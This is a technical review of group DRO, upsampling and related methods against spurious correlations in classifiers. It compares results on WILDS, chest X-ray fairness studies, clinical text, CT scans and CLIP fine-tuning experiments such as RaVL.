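Outside constructed benchmarks, researchers usually define groups by what the records contain, such as the hospital, the patient's age or sex, or the source of a text. The shortcut the model uses may be unknown, so these groups may not match it. Many studies also leave the label out of the definition, so that a group is all the patients of one hospital, sick and healthy together. The model may also have to work in places that supplied no training data. A 2025 systematic review, *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, reports that radiology models lost up to 24% in specificity (the share of healthy patients a model correctly clears) on external data.

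### Familiar and new groups in WILDS

*WILDS* contains ten datasets and distinguishes two kinds of shift between training and test data. In a subpopulation shift, every test group also appears in training, but in different proportions. In domain generalisation, the test groups are all new. Some of the datasets combine the two. The table gives results on the shifted test data. They are percentages, except for the poverty maps, where the measure is a correlation. Because the measures differ between datasets, only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

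| Dataset | What is new in the test data | ERM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| CivilComments | Nothing; all groups appear in training | 56.0 | 70.0 |
| Camelyon17 (tumours) | Hospital | 70.3 | 68.4 |
| iWildCam (wildlife photographs) | Cameras | 31.0 | 23.9 |
| RxRx1 (cell images) | Experimental batches | 29.9 | 23.0 |
| OGB-MolPCBA (molecules) | Molecular scaffolds | 27.2 | 22.4 |
| GlobalWheat (wheat heads) | Places and times | 51.2 | 47.9 |
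| FMoW (satellite images) | Years, but not regions | 32.3 | 30.8 |
| PovertyMap (satellite images) | Countries | 0.45 | 0.39 |
| Amazon (product reviews) | Reviewers | 53.8 | 53.3 |
| Py150 (program code) | Code repositories | 67.9 | 65.9 |

Group DRO scored 14 points above ERM on the one dataset with no new groups at test time, and below ERM on the other nine. Some of those nine differences are small relative to the variation between training runs, which was six or seven points on Camelyon17, for example. But on the wildlife photographs, cell images and molecules, group DRO scored five to seven points below ERM, well beyond the variation between runs on those datasets.

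This pattern follows from the objective, which covers only mixtures of the training groups, and data from a new hospital is not such a mixture. The training hospital with the highest loss may have the hardest images, and need not resemble the hospital where the model will be used.

Even the gain on CivilComments may come more from balancing the groups than from group DRO's changing weights. CORAL and IRM, two methods that try to make a network's features consistent across groups, reached 65.6% and 66.3% there. *WILDS* attributes these gains to its own implementation, which upsampled the minority group.

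### Demographic groups in medical images

In medical imaging, the groups are often demographic. In *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers*, Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2022) trained networks on two large collections of chest X-rays, MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert, to recognise a collapsed lung, a fracture or the absence of any finding. Under ERM, performance differed by race or ethnicity, by sex and especially by age. No method did significantly better on the worst group than upsampling the smaller demographic groups. Group DRO roughly matched upsampling, while Just Train Twice tended to do worse.

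Zong, Yang and Hospedales (*MEDFAIR*, 2022) trained more than 7,000 models to compare 11 methods on ten datasets, ranging in size from fewer than 200 brain scans to 370,955 chest X-rays. Their main measure was the AUROC, the probability that a model gives a random sick patient a higher score than a random healthy one, so 50% is no better than guessing. None of the methods, including group DRO and upsampling, significantly beat ERM on the worst group's AUROC, the gap between groups or overall AUROC. The same was true on data from other hospitals or scanners.

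"Not significantly better" is a weak statement here because the test detects only large differences in average rank. With 11 methods and about 20 combinations of dataset and demographic attribute, its standard formula requires a method to rank about 3.4 places better than ERM on average. The test could easily miss a small but real benefit. The study does rule out a large, consistent advantage like the one group DRO and upsampling have on Waterbirds.

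There may also have been little for the methods to correct. In CheXpert, 90.1% of the images of men and 89.8% of those of women show some finding, so a patient's sex is almost useless as a shortcut for this task. Age is a more useful one. In MIMIC-CXR, the share of images with a finding rises from 25% for patients aged 20 or under to 77% for those over 80. But upsampling by age alone makes the age groups equally common without changing these percentages, so a model can still use signs of age to predict illness. To break that link, the groups must be defined by both age and diagnosis.

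Zong and colleagues trained ERM models with many settings and compared three ways of choosing the final model. Choosing by the worst group's AUROC gave significantly better worst-group results than choosing by overall performance, with no significant loss in overall AUROC. This agrees with the benchmark experiments, in which group labels were often more useful for validation than for training.

### Levelling down

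A performance gap between groups can narrow because the model gets worse for the better-served groups, which philosophers call levelling down. Zhang and colleagues observed this in three methods that penalise a model for giving patients with the same diagnosis different scores in different groups. As they increased the penalty, the gap in error rates between ethnic groups shrank to zero, but AUROC fell in every group.

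Suppose a model is 90% accurate on group A and 80% on group B, and researchers consider three alternatives.

| Model | Group A | Group B | Worst group | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90% | 80% | 80% | 10 points |
| Alternative 1 | 82% | 80% | 80% | 2 points |
| Alternative 2 | 78% | 78% | 78% | 0 points |
| Alternative 3 | 94% | 83% | 83% | 11 points |

Ranking the models by the gap alone puts alternative 2 first, although it is less accurate than the original for both groups, and alternative 3 last, although it is more accurate for both. Ranking by worst-group accuracy corrects this, but it ties the original with alternative 1, which is less accurate for group A and no more accurate for the other group. Reporting both measures reveals that loss, because if the gap shrinks while worst-group accuracy stays the same, accuracy for the other group must have fallen. The two measures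 determine both accuracies when there are only two groups, but with more groups, readers need the accuracy of each.

Group DRO minimises the worst group's loss, so it does not reward a small gap in itself, but harm to group A does not affect the objective as long as group B is still the worst. Something like alternative 3 also occurs in practice. In Zong and colleagues' comparison, SWAD, which averages a network's parameters over many training steps, tended to improve every group but sometimes widened the gap. They suggest judging diagnostic models mainly by the worst group, and giving the gap priority when patients compete for a fixed resource, such as intensive-care beds.

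### Moving to another hospital

Group DRO looks better in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), at least at the hospital that supplied the training data. Yang, Zhang and colleagues trained 3,456 models on MIMIC-CXR, covering four diagnostic tasks and six methods, and compared how often each model missed illness in different demographic groups. With ERM, the rate of missed enlarged hearts differed by about 20 percentage points between patients aged 18–40 and those aged 80 and over. Some models trained with group DRO nearly closed this gap at a similar overall AUROC, as did some trained with DANN. DANN trains a second network to predict the demographic group from the first network's features, and removes demographic information by altering those features until the second network fails.

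A small gap between groups at the training hospital did not reliably mean a small gap elsewhere. Yang and colleagues tested the models on five other X-ray collections from the United States, Spain and Vietnam. Models with a higher overall AUROC at the training hospital usually had a higher one on the outside data too. For the gaps, the correlation between the training hospital and the outside data ranged from 0.98 to −0.50 across 16 combinations of task and attribute. It was positive but below 0.5 in three combinations and negative in another five, where models with the smallest gaps at the training hospital tended to have larger gaps elsewhere.

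A distribution shift can create a gap between groups by harming one more than the other. One ERM model, trained on CheXpert to recognise X-rays without any finding, wrongly cleared sick men and sick women about equally often. On MIMIC-CXR, that error rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men. Weights for men and women based on the CheXpert data could not have targeted this difference, because it did not exist there.

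DANN had the smallest average gap on external data, and choosing models whose features carried little demographic information worked better than choosing those with the smallest gap on data from the training source. Yang and colleagues report a p-value of about 10⁻¹¹⁷ for DANN's advantage over ERM, but the evidence is weaker than that suggests. A comparison over 42 settings cannot produce such a small p-value, and the calculation seems to treat 1,000 random resamples of the same results as independent observations.

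At the training hospital, models with smaller gaps in error rates between groups also did worse on other measures when the task was to recognise X-rays without findings. How well their predicted probabilities matched the true frequencies varied more between groups, and their average precision was lower.

### Strong associations between source and label

Balancing helps much more when the shortcut is strong and the groups capture it. In *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, Müller and Berens (2026) selected CheXpert images so that sex predicted fluid around the lungs in 95% of the training set. They then removed the association by upsampling the rare combinations of sex and diagnosis. They did not test group DRO.

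| Test images | ERM, AUROC | Upsampling, AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Original CheXpert test set | 79% | 88% |
| Association removed | 79% | 88% |
| Association reversed | 46% | 84% |

When the association was reversed, the ERM network ranked patients slightly worse than chance, while the network trained with upsampling lost only four points. The X-rays are real, but the researchers created the 95% association by discarding images, and it is much weaker in the full dataset. The result shows that balancing can correct for a severe, known shortcut in medical images, as earlier experiments with varied shortcut strength also suggested. It provides little evidence about how often hospitals face such shortcuts.

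After upsampling, a simple classifier could still predict the patient's sex from the features used for diagnosis with 67% accuracy, compared with 85% after ERM. Adding a penalty on statistical dependence between the diagnostic features and those for sex reduced this accuracy to 54%, close to chance, but raised AUROC on the reversed test set by only one point, which is within the variation between runs.

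Tan, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *DeconDTN-Toolkit*, ran a similar test on text. A classifier trained on clinical notes from two hospitals may learn to recognise each hospital by its abbreviations and predict the label that is most common there. The researchers resampled three collections of real text so that positive examples made up about 20% of one source and 80% of the other in training, then swapped these proportions in the test data. The table gives worst-group accuracy after the swap, in percent.

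| Method | Drug abuse in clinical notes | Patient mortality | Hate speech | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 83 | 37 | 51 | 57 |
| Group DRO | 84 | 36 | 50 | 57 |
| Upsampling | 87 | 47 | 58 | 64 |
| Subsampling | 87 | 47 | 61 | 65 |

Upsampling and subsampling removed the association between source and label, and did better than ERM on all three collections. Group DRO did no better than ERM on average, even though every source in the test data also appeared in training.

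The definition of the groups may explain this. Suppose each hospital is one group, and a model's predictions depend only on the hospital. It predicts "positive" for every note from the hospital where 80% are positive and "negative" for every note from the other, so it is right 80% of the time in both. The two groups have the same loss, so group DRO does not shift weight between them. Even if it did, the 80–20 split within each hospital would stay the same. After the swap, the same model is right only 20% of the time.

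Groups that combine hospital and label, as Waterbirds groups combine background and label, would expose the errors. Tan and colleagues built their toolkit on DomainBed, a software library that treats each source as one domain. Their version of group DRO may therefore have used sources as groups. If so, the result reflects the choice of groups more than the method.

The experiment tested two sources at a time and one direction of change. In that direction, worst-group accuracy on data like the training data did not predict accuracy after the swap well, even though the researchers had used it to choose their models.

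### A favourable result on CT scans

*Towards Fair and Robust Volumetric CT Classification* (Johnny, Guda and colleagues, 2026) reports better results with a modified group DRO than with weighted cross-entropy, which upweights the rarer class, or focal loss, which gives less weight to scans the network already classifies confidently. The network detects COVID-19 in chest CT scans from four medical centres, and each centre is one group. The score is the F1 averaged over the two classes, scans with and without COVID-19, and then over the centres.

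| Method | Centre 0 | Centre 1 | Centre 2 | Centre 3 | Mean F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted cross-entropy | 0.920 | 0.841 | 0.489 | 0.965 | 0.804 |
| Focal loss | 0.920 | 0.943 | 0.489 | 0.954 | 0.827 |
| Group DRO, no regulariser | 0.909 | 0.920 | 0.483 | 0.954 | 0.817 |
| Group DRO, α = 0.5 | 0.920 | 0.955 | 0.489 | 0.977 | 0.835 |

Regularised group DRO scored 3.1 points higher than weighted cross-entropy and 0.8 points higher than focal loss. The validation set has only 308 scans, so these leads amount to roughly 11 and three scans. Johnny and colleagues also used this set to decide when to stop training and to compare values of α, so the results favour settings that happened to suit these scans. Without the regulariser, group DRO scored below focal loss.

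The regulariser is meant to stop the weights from collapsing onto one centre. It uses the KL divergence between the group weights $w$ and equal weights $u$, multiplied by a constant α. In the usual form of this idea, the algorithm picks the weights that maximise

$$\sum_g w_g\,\ell_g \;-\; \alpha\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(w\,\|\,u), \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad w_g \propto \exp(\ell_g/\alpha),$$

where $\ell_g$ is the loss of group $g$. A small α puts nearly all the weight on the worst group, and a large one keeps the weights nearly equal. With four groups whose losses are 0.1, 0.6, 1.5 and 0.3, the worst group gets 76% of the weight at α = 0.5, 51% at α = 1 and 30% at α = 5.

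The published equations do not do this. They update the group weights as ordinary group DRO does, without α, and add the KL term only to the loss that trains the network. That term depends on the group weights and not on the network's parameters, so its gradient with respect to those parameters is zero and it cannot change what the network learns. Unless the code differs from the equations, the differences in score between values of α come from chance or the choice of stopping point. The scores are erratic, at 0.824 for α = 0.1, 0.726 for 0.3 and 0.835 for 0.5.

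Every method scores near 0.49 on centre 2, where even a perfect model would score only 0.5. The validation set has no COVID-19 scans from that centre, so the F1 for COVID-19 counts as zero. Johnny and colleagues attribute the low score to a scanner or protocol unlike those in the training data, although the training set includes 39 COVID-19 scans from centre 2. They conclude that reweighting cannot recover information the training data lack, which is correct in general but not supported by the centre 2 result.

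In a second task, Johnny and colleagues defined eight groups by gender and diagnosis. The smallest group, women with squamous cell carcinoma, had five training scans. Its F1 rose from 0.462 with focal loss to 0.636 with group DRO at α = 0.5, but was 0.375 at α = 0.3 and 0.316 at α = 1. This grouping targets rare combinations directly, but the evidence is again noisy.

### What caused the errors?

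A shortcut is only one possible reason for a model to do badly on a naturally occurring group. The group may be small, its images may be harder to read, or its labels may be less accurate. Zong and colleagues point out, for instance, that skin lesions tend to have less contrast on darker skin, so a model could be less accurate there even with perfectly balanced training data. These causes often occur together, and accuracy by group is not enough to separate them.

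Zhang and colleagues checked the labels of the MIMIC-CXR images, which a program had assigned from radiologists' written reports. A radiologist reread 1,200 reports that the program had marked as "no finding" and agreed with only 64.1% of the labels. Agreement was lowest for patients over 80, the age group on which the models also did worst. Some of the models' apparent errors on older patients may therefore be errors in the labels, and upweighting those patients would give the wrong labels more weight in training. But older patients also tend to have several illnesses at once, which makes both the images and the reports harder to interpret. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the source of such a gap in performance cannot be identified from the observed data without further assumptions.

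Yang and colleagues found that models whose features revealed more about a patient's age also had larger gaps between age groups, with a correlation of 0.82 for X-rays without findings. This correlation doesn't establish that the models used age as a shortcut, because a model can encode age without using it for the diagnosis, and the same training settings could affect both the encoding and the gap. Using a demographic attribute is also sometimes legitimate, as with sex and the risk of breast cancer.

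A drop in accuracy at a new site is ambiguous for a similar reason. In *WILDS*, ERM classified 93.2% of tissue images correctly at the training hospitals and 70.3% at a new one, but the new hospital's images could be harder to classify. Keeping the test images fixed and changing the training data rules out that explanation. For wheat detection, accuracy on the new sites was 49.6% when the training images came only from other places and 63.3% when some came from the new sites. This difference could still come from a shortcut that fails at the new sites or from wheat varieties missing from the first training set.

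Changing the suspected feature gives stronger evidence. Müller and Berens added an artificial noise pattern to retinal scans, and in training it accompanied signs of disease 95% of the time. ERM's AUROC was 99% on test scans without the pattern, 92% when the pattern was unrelated to disease, and 74% when it appeared mostly on healthy scans. Noise that only made the scans harder to read would not explain the further fall from 92% to 74%. Researchers cannot change a patient's sex in an X-ray this way, and the men and women in a selected set of X-rays may also differ in age, illness or the hospital that treated them.

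## Tests in contrastive image-text fine-tuning

The classifiers in the earlier experiments learned from labelled examples, whereas CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, learned from 400 million captioned images. Its image encoder turns a picture into a list of numbers called an embedding, and its text encoder does the same for a caption. Training moves the embeddings of an image and its caption closer together and those of mismatched pairs further apart. In zero-shot classification, a user writes a short text for each class, such as "a photo of a waterbird", and picks the class whose text embedding is closest to the picture's.

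Practitioners often fine-tune contrastive image-text models on smaller collections, for example chest X-rays with radiologists' reports. A model can learn a shortcut from a small collection: if most of the butterflies in it sit on flowers, the model may learn to match the word "butterfly" to flowers.

### The CLIP loss

For a batch of $N$ image-caption pairs, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *StarFT*, write the loss as

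$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CLIP}} = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\log\frac{e^{x_i\cdot y_i/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{x_i\cdot y_j/\tau}}+\log\frac{e^{x_i\cdot y_i/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{x_j\cdot y_i/\tau}}\right).$$

Here $x_i$ and $y_i$ are the embeddings of image $i$ and its caption, scaled to length 1, so that $x_i\cdot y_j$ measures how similar image $i$ is to caption $j$. The temperature τ controls how much small differences in similarity matter. The first term is the classification loss for picking an image's own caption out of the $N$ captions in the batch, and the second is the loss for picking a caption's own image out of the $N$ images. The other captions in the batch are the image's negatives.

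A pair's loss therefore depends on the other pairs in its batch. Suppose an image has a similarity of 0.3 to its own caption and 0.1 to any unrelated caption, and the temperature is 0.07. The table gives the first term of the loss for the same image, caption and model in three different batches.

| Other captions in the batch | Loss |
|---|---|
| 3 unrelated | 0.16 |
| 127 unrelated | 2.12 |
| 2 unrelated, 1 that fits the image equally well | 0.75 |

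### Why group methods do not carry over directly

Captions are free text and lack the class and group labels that group DRO and upsampling rely on. To create these labels, someone has to decide which words name the class and whether "sofa" counts as "couch". A caption may also mention the spurious attribute. If the caption is "a butterfly on a pink flower", using the flower to match it to the image is correct. Relying on the flower becomes a problem only when a user later classifies pictures with the word "butterfly" alone.

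Group DRO also needs a loss for each group. In ordinary classification, this is the average of losses that each depend on one example. In contrastive training, an example's loss also depends on the rest of the batch, so a group's loss can rise either because the model performs poorly on that group or because the batch happens to contain many similar captions. Group DRO would give the group more weight in either case.

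Some papers describe contrastive training itself as a form of DRO, but in a different sense. *Model Steering* (2025) writes the loss of a single image as a worst case over weightings of the captions. This is the formula for group DRO with a KL regulariser, except that captions replace groups and the temperature replaces the constant α. The weights go to the wrong captions that the model scores as most similar to the image. The formula does not give more weight to images from minority groups.

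### What upsampling does to a batch

In contrastive training, upsampling also changes which other examples the model must tell each example apart from. For a hypothetical version of Waterbirds with a caption for every image, the table shows how many of the other 127 pairs in a batch of 128 would, on average, come from the same group as a given image.

| Group of the image | Ordinary sampling | Upsampling |
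|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 93 | 32 |
| Landbird on water | 4.9 | 32 |
| Waterbird on land | 1.5 | 32 |
| Waterbird on water | 28 | 32 |

Upsampling also helps the majority groups. With ordinary sampling, a batch that includes a landbird on land has about 28 captions of waterbirds on water and one or two of waterbirds on land, so the model can reject nearly all the waterbird captions from the background alone. With upsampling, half of the waterbird captions describe birds on land, and the model has to use the bird itself to reject them. *SuperCLIP* (2025) makes a related point about rare concepts in general, which seldom appear together in a batch and so give contrastive training little to learn from.

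Upsampling also fills the batch with captions that fit more than one image. A caption such as "a duck in a forest" may fit many of the 32 other waterbirds on land, but the loss treats it as wrong for every image except its own, an error called a false negative. Upsampling increases the number of false negatives for the minority groups and reduces it for the largest group.

Exact repeats do little direct harm. The 32 or so waterbirds on land in an upsampled batch come from only 56 images, so about seven of them would repeat an image already in the batch. Identical captions have identical embeddings, so no change to the model can favour one over another. If $m$ captions in the batch are identical, the first term of the loss cannot fall below $\log m$, but this constant has no gradient. In the second term, each copy of the caption has a different image as its correct match. Averaged over the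 copies, the loss is lowest when all $m$ images are equally similar to the caption. Repeats do make the batch less varied, because they take up places that other negatives could have had.

Captions that mean the same but differ in wording are more harmful, because the model can tell them apart. Gao, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Contrastive Targets in Radiology Language-Image Pretraining*, analysed this for X-ray reports, where a statement such as "no pleural effusion" is true of many patients. Suppose $m$ texts in the batch are equally true of an image. A model that uses only content must score them equally, so its loss is at least $\log m$. It can reach a lower loss only by using something that identifies the original pair, such as the phrasing of the report or a marker on the X-ray. Once the model has learned all the content, any feature that raises only the original pair's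 score lowers the loss at a rate of $1-1/m$. If all the captions in its group fitted a waterbird on land, upsampling would raise $m$ for that image from about 2.5 to 33 on average, and this rate from 0.6 to 0.97.

Larger batches make the problem worse. At the start of training from scratch, the gradient has one part that favours every text that fits the image and another that favours only the original. If a fraction ω of the unpaired texts fit, the ratio of the second part's squared size to the first's is roughly

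$$\frac{\omega}{1-\omega}\,B$$

for a batch of $B$ pairs. With ω at 25%, the ratio is about 43 for a batch of 128 and 341 for a batch of 1,024.

Gao and colleagues observed both effects on MIMIC-CXR. With full reports and a batch size of 128, zero-shot AUROC rose to 66.1% and then fell to 60.1%, while the training loss kept falling. The model's similarity maps for an enlarged heart also shifted from the heart to markers and devices. At a batch size of 1,024, the model learned almost nothing. Both failures recurred on artificial pictures of cubes, spheres and cylinders with overlapping descriptions, so they are not specific to X-rays. When the researchers trained on single sentences, AUROC peaked at 68.2%. When they also counted every sentence that agreed with the image's report as a match, it peaked at 75.8% or 81.6%, depending on how they extracted the findings, and hardly fell afterwards.

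These experiments did not include upsampling, so its effect on false negatives is still only inferred from the loss. How much that effect matters also depends on the captions. In *Finetune like you pretrain*, Goyal, Kumar and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned CLIP on labelled images by turning each label into a caption such as "a photo of a small {class}". Many captions in a batch then described the same class, yet correcting for this overlap lowered accuracy. They call this result surprising, but it is less so if near-identical captions behave like exact repeats, whose opposing gradients cancel.

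Detailed captions are a harder case. *Which Negatives Matter?* (2026) reports that on four datasets of long captions, 86–99% of the negatives in a batch had a similarity of at least 0.8 to the right caption. This is weak evidence of near-duplicates, because the average similarity between any two captions in these datasets was 0.84–0.88. Each caption's closest match averaged 0.92–0.94, which is better evidence, though a high similarity score does not prove that a caption fits the other image.

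### The RaVL experiments

In *RAVL*, Varma, Delbrouck and colleagues (2024) ran the largest test of these methods in contrastive fine-tuning. They planted known shortcuts in fine-tuning data, checked that the models learned them, and compared six ways of fine-tuning, including their own method, RaVL (region-aware vision-language learning).

Some of the planted shortcuts were artificial, such as a red rectangle that accompanied one handwritten digit or one type of clothing. Others used COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with captions and labelled objects. The researchers selected COCO photographs so that one object appeared with another, such as people with couches. They built 620 datasets, 520 of them from COCO, and fine-tuned each model three times per dataset.

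A dataset qualified only if the model had learned the intended shortcut. In the couch example, adding people to the picture had to raise accuracy on couches by more than 10 percentage points and lower accuracy on some other class by more than 10 points. Both conditions had to hold in all three runs. This left 654 settings, each a combination of a planted shortcut and one of two pretrained CLIP models, CLIP-RN50 and the deeper CLIP-RN101. Of these, 363 used real photographs. The test images did not contain the planted correlation.

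Varma and colleagues did not give the methods group labels. RaVL's discovery stage had to infer them, using a separate set of images with class labels:

1. Divide each image into regions and compute an embedding for every region.
2. Cluster similar regions, so that one cluster might contain people and another couches.
3. Look at the misclassified images that contain a cluster's feature. Drop the cluster if the region that best matches the wrong class rarely belongs to it.
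4. Rank the remaining clusters by how much accuracy within a class differs between images with and without the feature.

The top-ranked cluster is the suspected shortcut. Across the 654 settings, 61.8% of the ten most typical regions in this cluster contained the planted feature, compared with 21.2% for a random ranking. The share rose to 91.1% in the 168 settings where the models had learned the strongest shortcuts.

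The researchers then labelled the fine-tuning images. An image's class was the class name that its caption mentioned, and its group also depended on whether it contained a region from the suspected cluster. They fine-tuned the image encoder and kept the text encoder frozen, so no method could change what the word "couch" meant to the model. The six methods were:

- Standard fine-tuning uses the CLIP loss alone.
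- Upsampled fine-tuning uses the same loss but draws pairs from minority groups more often.
- VL-ERM adds an ordinary classification loss to the CLIP loss and also upsamples.
- VL-GDRO is the same as VL-ERM except that group DRO replaces the average in the classification loss.
- Spurious-aware fine-tuning adds two losses that compare images with each other, one by class and one by spurious attribute.
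- RaVL adds losses on image regions. They pull regions outside the suspected cluster towards the right class name and push regions inside it away from the class names.

VL-GDRO minimises

$$0.8\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{CLIP}}+0.2\,\max_g L_g(\theta),$$

where $L_g$ is the average classification loss in group $g$. To compute it, the model scores each image against the class names, as in zero-shot classification. The class names are the same in every batch, so an image's classification loss no longer depends on the other pairs, and a group's loss has a clear meaning again. But the group DRO weights act only on this part of the objective. The CLIP loss, with four times the coefficient, still averages over whatever the batch contains.

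### What group DRO added to upsampling

Varma and colleagues report results for the 192 real-photograph settings in which the planted feature appeared in more than 60% of the top ten regions, and for the 106 of these in which it appeared in more than 80%. The table gives zero-shot accuracy in percent.

| Method | Overall, 192 settings | Worst group, 192 settings | Worst group, CLIP-RN50 only | Worst group, CLIP-RN101 only | Worst group, 106 settings |
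|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 64.0 | 31.4 | 35.8 | 28.9 | 31.0 |
| Upsampled | 66.6 | 37.8 | 36.7 | 38.4 | 37.7 |
| VL-ERM | 68.8 | 32.2 | 30.0 | 33.5 | 30.9 |
| VL-GDRO | 69.1 | 33.7 | 31.6 | 34.9 | 31.1 |
| Spurious-aware | 69.8 | 33.6 | 31.6 | 34.8 | 30.7 |
| RaVL | 69.8 | 39.1 | 36.9 | 40.4 | 40.8 |

VL-GDRO's worst-group accuracy was 2.3 percentage points higher than that of standard fine-tuning, but the two methods differ in three ways. Among the first four methods, each adds one change to the method before it, so the effects can be separated. The next table gives the change in worst-group accuracy at each step, in percentage points.

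| Ingredient added | 192 settings | CLIP-RN50 | CLIP-RN101 | 106 settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upsampling | +6.4 | +0.9 | +9.5 | +6.7 |
| Classification loss | −5.6 | −6.7 | −4.9 | −6.8 |
| Group DRO weights | +1.5 | +1.6 | +1.4 | +0.2 |

Upsampling helped, the added classification loss cancelled most of that gain, and group DRO recovered a little of it. VL-GDRO was 4.2 points worse than standard fine-tuning on CLIP-RN50 but 6.0 points better on CLIP-RN101, mainly because upsampling helped CLIP-RN101 far more. The group DRO weights contributed almost the same amount in both cases.

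It is unclear why the classification loss hurt the worst group. It raised overall accuracy by 2.2 points, so the models learned something about the classes. The class labels, which came from captions, may have been too crude, since this loss gives a photograph with several objects only one label, while its caption can mention them all. Another possibility is that the image encoder fitted the labels closely during up to 100 passes through the data, which would also leave group DRO with little loss to reweight.

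The group DRO effect is too small to interpret with confidence. Varma and colleagues give confidence intervals for the discovery results but not for these accuracies. In those of the 106 settings with strong shortcuts (gaps of more than 30 points), the effect also changed sign, with VL-GDRO beating VL-ERM by 2.9 points on CLIP-RN50 but trailing it by 1.5 on CLIP-RN101.

All the worst-group accuracies are low. The COCO tasks had between two and five classes, so guessing would give 20% to 50% accuracy. Even the best method's average worst-group accuracy was within that range.

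### RaVL's lead over upsampling

The paper reports an 8.2% improvement in worst-group accuracy. This figure is relative and covers only the 106 settings with the best discovery, where RaVL scored 40.8% and upsampled fine-tuning scored 37.7%, a difference of 3.1 points. The difference was 1.3 points over all 192 settings and 0.2 points on CLIP-RN50.

The 192 settings include the 106, which implies that in the other 86, upsampled fine-tuning had a worst-group accuracy of about 37.9% and RaVL about 37.0%. RaVL's advantage came entirely from the 106 settings in which it had found the shortcut most accurately. Someone with a real dataset could not check whether RaVL had found the shortcut accurately, because that requires already knowing what the shortcut is.

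RaVL's lead in worst-group accuracy was larger on individual regions (5.6 points over the 192 settings) than on whole images. This fits its purpose, since only RaVL's extra losses train the model on regions.

This restriction also affects what the results show about group DRO and upsampling, because both used the groups inferred by RaVL's first stage, and those groups would have been least reliable in the 171 excluded real-photograph settings. The groups in the remaining settings also contained errors. The selection criterion covers only the ten most typical regions of a cluster, so a cluster could meet it and still miss many of the people in the photographs. Images with missed people would then be put in the wrong groups.

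The comparison with standard fine-tuning may slightly overstate the benefit of every remedy. The researchers kept only settings in which standard fine-tuning had produced a large gap, and some of those gaps will have been large partly by chance. They required the gap to appear in three separate runs, which limits this bias. The bias does not affect comparisons among the remedies.

Tuning is a more serious concern for group DRO. All the methods used an initial learning rate of 0.00005, a batch size of 128 and early stopping, and the coefficients of 0.8 and 0.2 were fixed. Varma and colleagues report no search over L2 penalties, the step size for the group weights or the adjustment for small groups. On Waterbirds and CelebA, group DRO worked or failed depending on the L2 penalty. The RaVL experiments therefore show only that group DRO added little to upsampling when it was untuned, used inferred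 groups and made up a small share of the objective. A tuned version with more weight might do better.

### Group DRO on CLIP with annotated groups

An earlier study by Yang, Nushi and colleagues (2023), a different team from the one behind *Change is Hard*, tested group DRO under better conditions. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Multi-modal Models during Fine-tuning* used Waterbirds with its correct group labels. The team tuned the learning rate and L2 penalty separately for ERM, group DRO and the contrastive methods, and stopped training at the best worst-group validation accuracy. They froze both of CLIP's encoders and trained only the projection layers, which map the encoders' outputs into the shared embedding space.

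CLIP's errors depended on the background even before it was trained on any Waterbirds data. CLIP-RN50 classified 93.4% of landbirds on land correctly but only 44.9% of those on water. A larger model, CLIP-ViT, did worst on a different group, waterbirds on land, with 34.0% correct, but it also misclassified almost half of the waterbirds on water. On CelebA, CLIP was no less accurate on blond men, so the researchers left that dataset out.

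Their own method adds several losses to the CLIP loss on captions made from class names. Some separate the classes, and another separates groups. One version of the group loss compares images and needs a background label for each, while the other compares texts and needs only a description of the suspected shortcut. The table gives accuracy in percent, with the average weighted by the groups' training proportions.

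| Method | CLIP-RN50, average | CLIP-RN50, worst group | CLIP-ViT, average | CLIP-ViT, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 90.8 | 44.9 | 88.5 | 34.0 |
| ERM | 93.5 | 54.4 | 96.8 | 58.1 |
| Group DRO | 83.3 | 73.7 | 94.1 | 90.8 |
| CLIP loss | 81.3 | 77.1 | 97.2 | 89.7 |
| Spurious-aware, text version | 84.7 | 77.5 | 97.1 | 89.7 |
| Spurious-aware, image version | 83.2 | 77.5 | 96.9 | 90.5 |

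Group DRO's worst-group accuracy was 19 points above ERM's on CLIP-RN50 and 33 points above it on CLIP-ViT. Fine-tuning with the plain CLIP loss did about as well without using group labels in training. It beat group DRO by 3.4 points on CLIP-RN50 and trailed it by 1.1 points on CLIP-ViT, which is about seven of the 642 test images in the worst group. Yang and colleagues stress the spurious-aware method's gains of 23 and 32 points over ERM, but it was at most 0.8 points better than the plain CLIP loss.

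The second term of the CLIP loss may explain part of this result. It penalises a model for giving images of the same class different similarities to the class name, as a model that relies on the background does. The stopping point also matters, because it was chosen for every method using group labels in the validation set. Average accuracy on CLIP-RN50 was 81.3%, 9.5 points below the model without fine-tuning, which suggests that this selection considerably lowered accuracy on the common groups while raising it on the rare ones.

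The advantage of the CLIP loss over ERM did not extend to a second test. Most ImageNet photographs of baby pacifiers include a baby, and CLIP-RN50 recognised only 30.8% of pacifiers shown without a baby. After fine-tuning on pacifiers and water bottles, this rose to 91.7% with the CLIP loss, 93.1% with group DRO and 96.2% with ERM. With only 50 test images per class, the differences between the three methods mean little, but ERM was clearly enough to correct this shortcut.

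Yang and colleagues also compared heat maps of influential pixels with the position of the bird. On the worst group, the overlap score for CLIP-RN50 was 0.13 with the plain CLIP loss, 0.27 with group DRO and 0.59 with the image version of their method. On CLIP-ViT, group DRO scored slightly lower than ERM (0.64 against 0.68), despite its much higher worst-group accuracy. Heat maps are an imperfect guide to what a model uses, and here the overlap scores do not match accuracy well.

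Group DRO's large effect in this study is compatible with its small effect in the RaVL experiments. The Waterbirds comparison used ERM without upsampling, so group DRO's lead includes any benefit from balanced sampling. VL-ERM already upsampled, so VL-GDRO's lead over it reflects only the group weights that change during training. The two studies also differ in the accuracy of the group labels, the amount of tuning, the layers they trained and the share of the objective that group DRO controlled. Neither study varies these factors one at a time.

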